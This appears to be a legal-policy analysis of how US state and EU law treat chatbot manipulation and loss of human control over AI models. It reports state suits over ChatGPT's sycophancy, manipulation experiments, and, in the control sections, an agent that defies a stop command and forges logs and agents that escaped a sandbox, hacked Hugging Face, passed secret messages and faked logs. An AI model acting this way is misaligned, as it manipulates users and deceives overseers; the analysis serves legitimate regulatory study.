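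State attorneys general enforce similar statutes. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed their own suit against OpenAI in a state court, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

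The complaints allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, as Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports. The states also say that OpenAI told the public its safety testing was adequate while weakening safeguards to raise revenue.

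The eight states suing OpenAI rely mainly on their consumer protection statutes and on public nuisance, a claim that OpenAI endangered residents' health. Nebraska also invokes a state law on age-appropriate design for online services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

The claim about safety testing may be the easiest to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal test results without deciding how ChatGPT influenced anyone. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) describes the allegation as knowingly misleading the public, but some of the statutes require less than that. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act covers deception even if it misled nobody. It reserves civil penalties for wilful violations, which include those the company should have recognised. Idaho's act applies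 if a company knew, or with due care should have known, what it was doing. The December 2025 letter will make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen these problems, at least from then on.

The states want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that these models are aligned with human values. The states are therefore seeking a conditional ban on a kind of AI system under laws about misleading customers. A judge who found that OpenAI had exaggerated its safety testing could order it to stop exaggerating, but would struggle to use that finding to justify an order about self-improvement. The judge would also have no agreed test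 for whether a model was aligned.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and would add more, but conceded that no system can be perfect (McLaughlin (2026), in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards that apply by default to users under 18. Some of the alleged conduct may predate the teen version OpenAI introduced in August, but the states say the new safeguards do not show that ChatGPT is now safe enough. As of mid-October, the suits had been filed but no court had ruled on the allegations.

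### Votes, beliefs and slow harm

All of these laws are poorly suited to non-commercial influence. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices directly related to transactional decisions, and section 5 covers practices in commerce. If a political party puts a free chatbot on its website and the chatbot learns to frighten voters with invented crimes, neither law is likely to apply. The GDPR would restrict the party's use of data about voters' opinions, but the chatbot would not need such data to tell a story that frightens everybody.

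Commercial chatbots can also change what people believe without changing what they buy. Suppose a subscriber becomes convinced, after many conversations with a chatbot, that his neighbours are spying on him. If he would have renewed his subscription anyway, an authority cannot easily point to a distorted transactional decision. The eight states address delusions partly by suing over what OpenAI said about safety. This approach works only if a company made statements about safety or had a duty to warn its customers. Even then, a court could rule against the company on its marketing without deciding when a chatbot may agree with a deluded user.

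EU law offers a starting point for addressing harm that builds up over months, because keeping a subscription is a transactional decision and a "course of conduct" can be a commercial practice. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the directive already reaches addictive design. But this kind of harm raises a different difficulty, because an authority would still have to explain how hundreds of individually harmless conversations led to a renewal. It would normally consider how an average consumer would react, even though the chatbot has spent those months adapting to one person. The proposed switch for simulated relationships would spare the authority that task, but it leaves the decision to the user, and someone who has grown attached to a chatbot over eight months is unlikely to switch the relationship off.

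## Measuring whether a system manipulates people

An authority that cannot find out what a company intended can still measure how the company's chatbot affects users. Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with subscribers who are about to cancel. The company shows the plea to 1,000 of them, picked at random, and not to another 1,000. In the first group, 180 people keep their subscription, compared with 120 in the second.

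### What a difference of six points proves

The plea raised the share of people who stayed from 12% to 18%, a difference of 6 percentage points. Random groups nearly always differ a little by chance, so the authority also needs a margin of error. The standard error is the square root of (0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000) + (0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from about 3 to 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because a random draw decided who saw the plea, the groups should not differ much in other ways, such as how lonely their members were.

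This is good evidence that the plea led people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. If the plea drove nobody to leave, about 60 of the 180 stayed because of it. The test cannot identify those 60, so the probability that any one of the 180 stayed because of the plea is about one in three. A regulator can use that result, but a subscriber suing for a refund would usually have to show that the plea more likely than not changed her mind, and this test would not be enough.

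The test also leaves much of the EU's manipulation ban unproved. It doesn't show that the plea is the kind of technique the ban covers, because perhaps any interruption makes some people reconsider. Suppose the company had shown a third group of 1,000 a plain reminder that their chat history would end with the subscription, and 165 had stayed. The plea would then have added only 1.5 percentage points to what an honest message achieves, with an interval from about −2 to 5, so its emotional content might have had no effect. The test doesn't establish impaired judgement either, because some of the 60 may have thought again and sensibly decided that they liked the service. Another month's subscription at €10 is also far below significant harm. Consumer law requires less, so the same figures would go much further towards proving a breach of it.

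Companies routinely run comparisons of this kind, called A/B tests. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports one in which an online retailer tested a chatbot on 44,000 consumers who had asked for help before buying, while keeping prices and everything else the same. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a field test on 100 websites that measures revenue and orders as well as returns, cancellations and complaints. An authority should ask for both kinds of figures, because a technique that raises both sales and refunds has probably led people to buy things they did not want.

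A/B tests also help prove fault. A company that saw the six-point difference and kept the plea knew that the plea affected subscribers' decisions. If it chose the plea because of that difference, it arguably had the objective of changing those decisions. But companies measure what they care about, so the company will know how many subscribers stayed but may never have checked whether they became more isolated.

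| Evidence | What it supports best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | The technique changed people's decisions | Why it worked, and whether it seriously harmed anyone |
| Coded transcripts | The system used a manipulative or deceptive technique, or produced an output on a statutory list | Whether the technique influenced anyone |
| Company A/B tests and internal metrics | The effect on real customers, and what the company knew or aimed at | Anything the company did not record |
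| Tests with simulated users | The behaviour is foreseeable and reproducible | How real people would respond |

### Identifying the technique

Researchers can find out which techniques a chatbot uses by collecting its messages and sorting them by written criteria. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) did this for six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers independently classified 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or describing the companion grabbing them by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

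The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies. This may be the most useful result for a regulator, because it suggests that a provider can build a companion that lets people leave. The result would help prove negligence, or a lack of adequate safeguards under a test like the EU's.

Benchmarks automate the same work. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour, including flattery, posing as a person and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. Three of the same models judged the answers, which risks bias. When judging favouritism towards a company's own products, the Gemini judge was more lenient with Gemini models than the other two judges were. On average, the behaviour appeared in 48% of conversations. This figure is mainly of historical interest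 because the models date from 2024 or earlier. It is also a poor guide to how often manipulation occurs in ordinary use, since the prompts were designed to provoke it.

A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), uses longer conversations. It tested ten leading models in 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. In evaluations that tested for harmful behaviour, the models avoided it only 53.1% of the time, though these evaluations cover many harms besides manipulation. The judge was again a language model, and its verdict matched that of most human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. One wrong verdict in six may be tolerable for ranking models, but it would be worrying if a fine depended on a single conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unsettled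 when an attempt to keep someone engaged becomes manipulative. A judge model cannot settle this, because it applies whatever definition its developers wrote.

According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), simulated users disclose more about themselves than real users do, give more positive feedback and are more easily satisfied. A chatbot that manipulates only annoyed users who want to cancel might therefore look harmless when tested on simulated ones. Simulated users are better suited to showing that an output is reproducible, since the repeated runs expose no real person to it.

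### Manipulative messages that do not work

Even a perfect count of manipulative messages would not show that they influenced anyone. The best evidence for this is from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topic was a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. For a second group, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided arguments on cards.

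In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given a goal without that instruction. Having a goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation. The two versions changed participants' views on policy about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but the model may have used appeals to fear mostly with people who were already resisting. A regulator therefore needs separate evidence of whether a system uses manipulative techniques and whether those techniques change people's views.

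The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. None of the three countries is in the EU, so an EU authority could not simply adopt these figures. The researchers also ran simulated conversations, which contained more manipulative cues than the real ones, so simulation can exaggerate a problem as well as hide it.

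### Showing that judgement was impaired

People often change their minds because they have understood something better, so an experiment can show that a technique impaired their judgement only if it reveals something about how they decided.

One way to assess whether a system manipulates people is to ask why they keep using it. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds. Four other tactics had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people went on writing, but enjoyment did not. Among a sample of those who replied to a manipulative farewell, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. This is fairly strong evidence that the tactics worked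 against people's wishes. However, the participants were paid and had been told to say goodbye, so people who actually had somewhere to be might behave differently. The largest average increase in time was also only 82 seconds, which is less alarming than the headline finding of up to 14 times more engagement suggests.

A cleverer method is to test whether a system can steer people toward options they have no good reason to prefer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". The sponsored titles were therefore no better than the rest on average, and unbiased readers would have chosen one about 20% of the time. Among readers using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was 26.8% with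 a chatbot that only listed them first and 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them, so the persuasion mattered far more than the chat format.

When the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose, 40.7% of readers still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one in six reported any bias. An open warning and a "Sponsored" label together produced no statistically significant reduction in the effect. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated an earlier offer to swap the book for a dollar. In the groups exposed to persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it changed their minds. It is hard to say whether the others liked their book or merely disliked admitting a mistake.

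Warnings can also serve as a test. If people decide differently once they know what a chatbot is doing, their earlier decision probably depended on their not knowing. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with several kinds of warning, in which 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without a warning, and 53.7% with a simple alert at the right moment. The groups had only about 30 people each, and a warning may make users suspicious of good advice too, so an authority would want to repeat the test with harmless recommendations. 80% of participants did not flag a single manipulative message, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a company's chatbot does not manipulate people.

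### Persuasion by argument

The largest experiments on AI's influence mostly study persuasion by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

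The AI models moved people by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters, even though they could see what the AI would have written in their place. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A last experiment offered people a £1 bonus that they could give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

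The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and the number of claims predicted how much people changed their views.

If all 37 claims are true and relevant, and the person weighs them, she may change her mind substantially without being manipulated. The European Commission treats accurate information and openness about one's aims as signs of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues similarly call persuasion rational if it succeeds only when the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. A rule based only on the size of the effect would penalise a chatbot for convincing patients to finish their antibiotics.

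Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally persuasive. The same 14-point shift could therefore come from honest or dishonest persuasion, and a regulator would have to fact-check the transcripts to know which. A large number of true claims could also overwhelm a person's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this and expected views formed without much thought to fade faster. In a follow-up survey, the AI's effect had lasted at least as well as that of the human persuaders. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since people can keep a view they never properly examined.

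### What "highly effective" could mean

A legislator might want to reserve the strictest rules for systems that are "highly effective" at manipulation. AI developers already use similar thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability level for models with "powerful manipulative capabilities", and the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory and says it covers models that people could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could lead to severe harm. This wording may be enough for a company that interprets its own policy, but a court would need a more definite threshold. The law would also have to cover chatbots that learn to manipulate without anyone misusing them.

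Effect size is the obvious candidate for a measure. In the subscription example, the company would say that its plea raised retention by 6 percentage points, while its critics would say that it kept 50% more customers. Both would be right, so a rule should specify that effects be measured in percentage points. It should also specify the comparison, because the plea raises retention by 6 points compared with saying nothing, but by only 1.5 points compared with an honest reminder.

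A comparison with human persuaders is easier to grasp, but the result depends on the humans chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues tested general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a rule for AI that is "more persuasive than an expert" could cover most leading chatbots merely because they argue well. A provider might also escape the rule by making its chatbot write more slowly. The comparison would work better as a reason to require further tests than as part of a ban.

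Scale matters because small effects add up. An effect of 6 percentage points among five million subscribers changes 300,000 decisions. However, this total depends mostly on how popular a service is, and a small company's chatbot could be far more manipulative. Scale is a sensible factor when a regulator chooses which cases to pursue or a court sets a fine.

Durability also seems a useful test for some rules, since most persuasion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on political views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first one. A rule about beliefs might reasonably require a lasting effect, but a rule about payments should not, and an effect on a vote has to last only until polling day.

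The most workable way to define manipulation is probably to compare a system's message with an honest one that serves the same purpose, testing both on the kind of people who use the system. This isolates the effect of the manipulation. A test would need about 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points. A company with millions of users can run such a test in an afternoon, but a regulator that has to recruit volunteers would struggle, so the rule would have to give the regulator a right to the company's data.

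### Harm to a few

All of these thresholds rely on averages, which can conceal the cases that matter most. If a companion's pleas add two minutes a day to the average user's time, every user may be staying two minutes longer, or 990 users out of 1,000 may be ignoring the pleas while the other ten stay an extra three hours and twenty minutes. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It describes users who were drawn into much longer sessions than they intended by validating, seemingly affectionate replies, and warns that people prone to addictive behaviour are at particular risk.

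An authority can look for harm concentrated in particular groups by analysing the heaviest users, or groups such as fifteen-year-olds, separately. These analyses may still miss rare harm. If a technique seriously harms one user in 1,000, a test that exposes 1,000 people to it has a 37% chance of containing no cases. Even if a test of that size finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, or 3,000 people on a service with a million users.

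Researchers may not knowingly expose people to serious harm, so larger experiments would not solve the problem. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason their study used small stakes and did not test for the "significant harm" in the EU's ban. People in a crisis are also unlikely to sign up for an online study. Evidence of serious harm therefore has to come from outside the laboratory, from sources such as chat logs, medical records and complaints. An authority could compare users who came to harm with similar users who did not, and check whether the first group had received more of the manipulative messages. The company would answer that lonely people both use companion chatbots more and suffer more, which is often true. The authority's case would be stronger if it also had an experiment showing that the same messages change what people do. Under the EU's ban, the authority can act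 before the harm occurs if the harm is reasonably likely.

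## How statutes define loss of human control

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a company to report a loss of control over its AI model only if that loss kills or injures somebody. New York and Illinois have largely copied the law. The European Union's definition of loss of control does not require an injury, but EU rules may not apply inside a laboratory.

Suppose a frontier developer lets a model manage a cluster of computers. An engineer tells the model to stop a long calculation. The model instead moves the calculation to another machine and edits the activity log so that the monitoring system shows the calculation as finished. Two days later a colleague notices the discrepancy and shuts everything down. Nobody is harmed. Most people would call this a small loss of control, but the laws treat it very differently.

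### Catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying the model will materially contribute to harm on a very large scale. The harm must be either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

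1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not define evasion or control. The cluster agent evaded its developer's control in the ordinary sense, but its behaviour meets the act's definition only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on the required scale. The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If an escaped model stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 600 separate incidents.

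The second item covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it. It is worded this way because a model has no guilty mind. But murder and theft depend on intent, and the act doesn't specify what intent to assume the human had. A model that transfers money because it misread an invoice has done what a thief does, but a human who made the same mistake would not be a thief. The third item avoids this problem because a court can decide whether a model evaded control without comparing it to a criminal.

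A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. These duties apply even if no incident has occurred.

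### Four reportable incidents

All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". The act lists four.

| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), modifies them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, apparently on the catastrophic scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
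| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A loss of control is reportable if it causes even one injury, such as a broken wrist. If no one is injured, even serious damage is not reportable under the loss-of-control item, and the second item would clearly apply only if the damage exceeded $1 billion. The act does not define "loss of control", so a court would have to distinguish it from an ordinary malfunction.

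Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the month the bill passed, lists changes made to satisfy opponents. The changes limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits.

The cluster agent could meet only the item on deception. It edited a log to mislead its developer's monitoring system, and did so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", as the act requires. It is harder to decide whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator might argue that a model that forges a log over a trivial calculation might do the same when much more is at stake. The developer would answer that a calculation that runs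 two days too long endangers nobody. The act provides no way to measure the increase in risk, and the developer makes the first assessment.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

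Because the 15 days run from discovery, a company that rarely checks its logs will have less to report. At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The review uncovered Anthropic's own three intrusions. The reporting rule does not require such a review, though a large developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents.

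### The break-in that nobody had to report

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Hugging Face incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a flaw in a service that fetched software for them, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test.

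Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. A spokesperson later told the news site Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the item on deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED gives the exclusion as part of the explanation for the result. If the agents had injured somebody during the test, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control.

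The item on deception deserved more attention than it got. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went through the thresholds for computing power, spending, deaths or injuries, and financial damage, but neither she nor Snow mentioned deception in that exchange. Later in August, the research organisation METR published an independent investigation. Mission Local reports that it found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against the developer, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks. The state could have argued that the incident revealed an increased risk of a far more damaging attack. OpenAI could have replied that agents trying to cheat on a test were nowhere near killing 50 people. Either side might have won, because "materially increased"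 is so vague.

No report of a critical safety incident had become public by December 2026. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports, Snow named none. Companies may still have filed some, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish anonymised information about them each year, starting in 2027. Snow acknowledged that the known incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had come to light through voluntary disclosure. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

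SB 53's high reporting threshold fits poorly with the act's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators neither act too early nor wait too long. A rule that requires a report only after an injury provides much of that evidence too late. The paper also lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs. There is still a case for a high threshold, because agents often stray from their instructions in tests, and an office that received a report of every episode might miss the important ones.

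OpenAI has asked for a stricter law too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This change would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring an injury, but not the cluster agent, which never left its developer's own computers.

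### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the new version became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and adopts California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. Some news reports still use the term "critical harm", which comes from the repealed version.

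The rewrite removed two provisions that would have mattered for loss of control. Under the original text, a model's autonomous behaviour was a reportable incident if no user had requested it and it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording fits both the cluster agent and the Hugging Face break-in much better than the current text does, because it requires neither an injury nor deception. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the original bill would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum calls this strict liability, but the word "unreasonable" suggests something closer to negligence.

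New York's final act improves on California's reporting rule. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says California's duty arises only when an incident has definitely taken place. New York's penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The responsible office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to request information about near misses without a new statute.

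One clause in the RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, but it need not cover whether humans can control the model. A developer that knows its model resists shutdown could therefore still deploy it under this clause by filing the statement and paying its share.

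Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions in the other two states but adds mandatory independent audits. An engrossed version of the bill, from before final passage, has New York's 72-hour limit, the same maximum penalties and a similar bar on operating without a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In that version, annual audits begin in 2028.

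The Illinois audits could partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. Under the engrossed text, auditors see unredacted documents and assess the company's internal controls, so they might notice that the company never checks its logs. They report on whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, but they cannot stop it from releasing a model.

### The European Union's definition

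The AI Act addresses loss of control through its rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention, along with models that copy themselves. The recital creates no duties, but Article 55 requires providers to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure.

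The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. It defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources. The cluster agent is a good example because the engineer could not stop it for two days. The definition does not require anyone to have been hurt.

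The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. This overlaps with the ban in Article 5(1)(a), but the Code addresses models that could target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", whereas the ban can protect one person. The Code would apply to a model that could send a tailored lie to every voter in a country, even if nobody had used it that way, but probably not to a companion chatbot that pleads with one lonely subscriber. The Code also lists persuasion as a means of harmful manipulation, although the European Commission treats lawful persuasion as outside the ban.

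Article 55 requires providers to adequately manage the risk that a model escapes human control, but it does not forbid them to supply a model that might. The Code goes further, because its signatories promise not to proceed with a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Code's general requirements.

SB 53 has a similar effect. If a large developer's framework promises not to release a model that can evade the developer's monitoring, releasing one violates the law. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites an assessment by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned similar promises to pause development.

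The Commission can intervene more forcefully in individual cases. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers let the Commission stop a particular model after finding a problem, but they do not specify in advance which models developers may not build.

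The EU's reporting duty is narrower than the Code's definition of loss of control. The Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The cluster agent caused none of these. Under the Code, signatories should also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies out its own weights. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. The AI Office has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, but neither company is publicly known to have filed a report under Article 55.

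### Failures inside the laboratory

If the cluster agent ran on an unreleased model, its developer could argue that the AI Act did not apply at all, because Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release. Recital 97 similarly leaves out a company's own models when they are used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

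There are good arguments against reading the exclusion so broadly. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of their models, and these words would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the provisions is to require providers to account for a model's development once they release it. But this would come too late for an escape that happened months earlier, and it would never apply to a model the provider decided not to release.

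The exclusion would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. According to KQED, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion might cover the unreleased model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market. Investigators would then have to work out what each model did in an attack that involved about 700 agents.

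The Commission might also rely on the rule that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, since they broke into another company's servers. However, the Act describes such testing as something a company does outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had intended its test to stay inside one. That wording gives the developer a serious defence, even though it would be odd for the Act to cover a planned trial with volunteers and not an accidental attack on a third party.

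California's SB 53 avoids this problem because it covers development and internal use, and it requires incident reports to state whether an incident was associated with internal use. A developer whose unreleased model injures a laboratory technician must therefore report the injury. A legislature could combine California's coverage of unreleased models with the Code's definition. Developers would then have to report any serious failure to stop or redirect their models, released or not.

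### What each definition depends on

Four kinds of test appear in these texts.

| Test | Where it appears | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Loss-of-control incidents in the three state laws | An agent ignores a stop command and injures a factory worker | The Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody |
| Behaviour | Deception incidents in the same laws | A model forges logs to hide that it is probing a power grid | A model that openly refuses to stop |
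| Capability | Risk thresholds in developers' frameworks and under the Code | A model that could disable its monitoring but has never tried | A weaker model that disables its monitoring anyway |
| Human ability to intervene | Loss of control in the Code | The cluster agent | Agents that attack another company but stop when told to |

An outcome is the easiest of these to prove. A hospital record shows that somebody was injured, although the state must still show that a loss of control caused the injury. However, a definition based on outcomes does not cover an escape that happens to cause no harm.

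Tests of behaviour can apply earlier, but what they cover depends on which behaviour the drafter chooses. The state laws test for deception, so they treat a model that secretly ignores a command more strictly than one that ignores it openly. This is partly justified, because operators can respond when they see a model ignoring a command. But if the model has spread to machines its developer cannot reach, knowing that it ignores commands may not help much.

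Capability is useful for deciding which models need precautions, because a developer can assess it before release. The bills to ban superintelligence also rely mainly on capability. However, defining loss of control by capability would include powerful models that always obey and exclude less powerful models that do not.

The ability to intervene comes closest to what people mean by control, and an obvious precaution is to make sure that somebody can turn the system off. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics considered this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. This is a strong objection to requiring a shutdown switch for every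 copy, but a much weaker one to requiring it for models on a developer's own computers.

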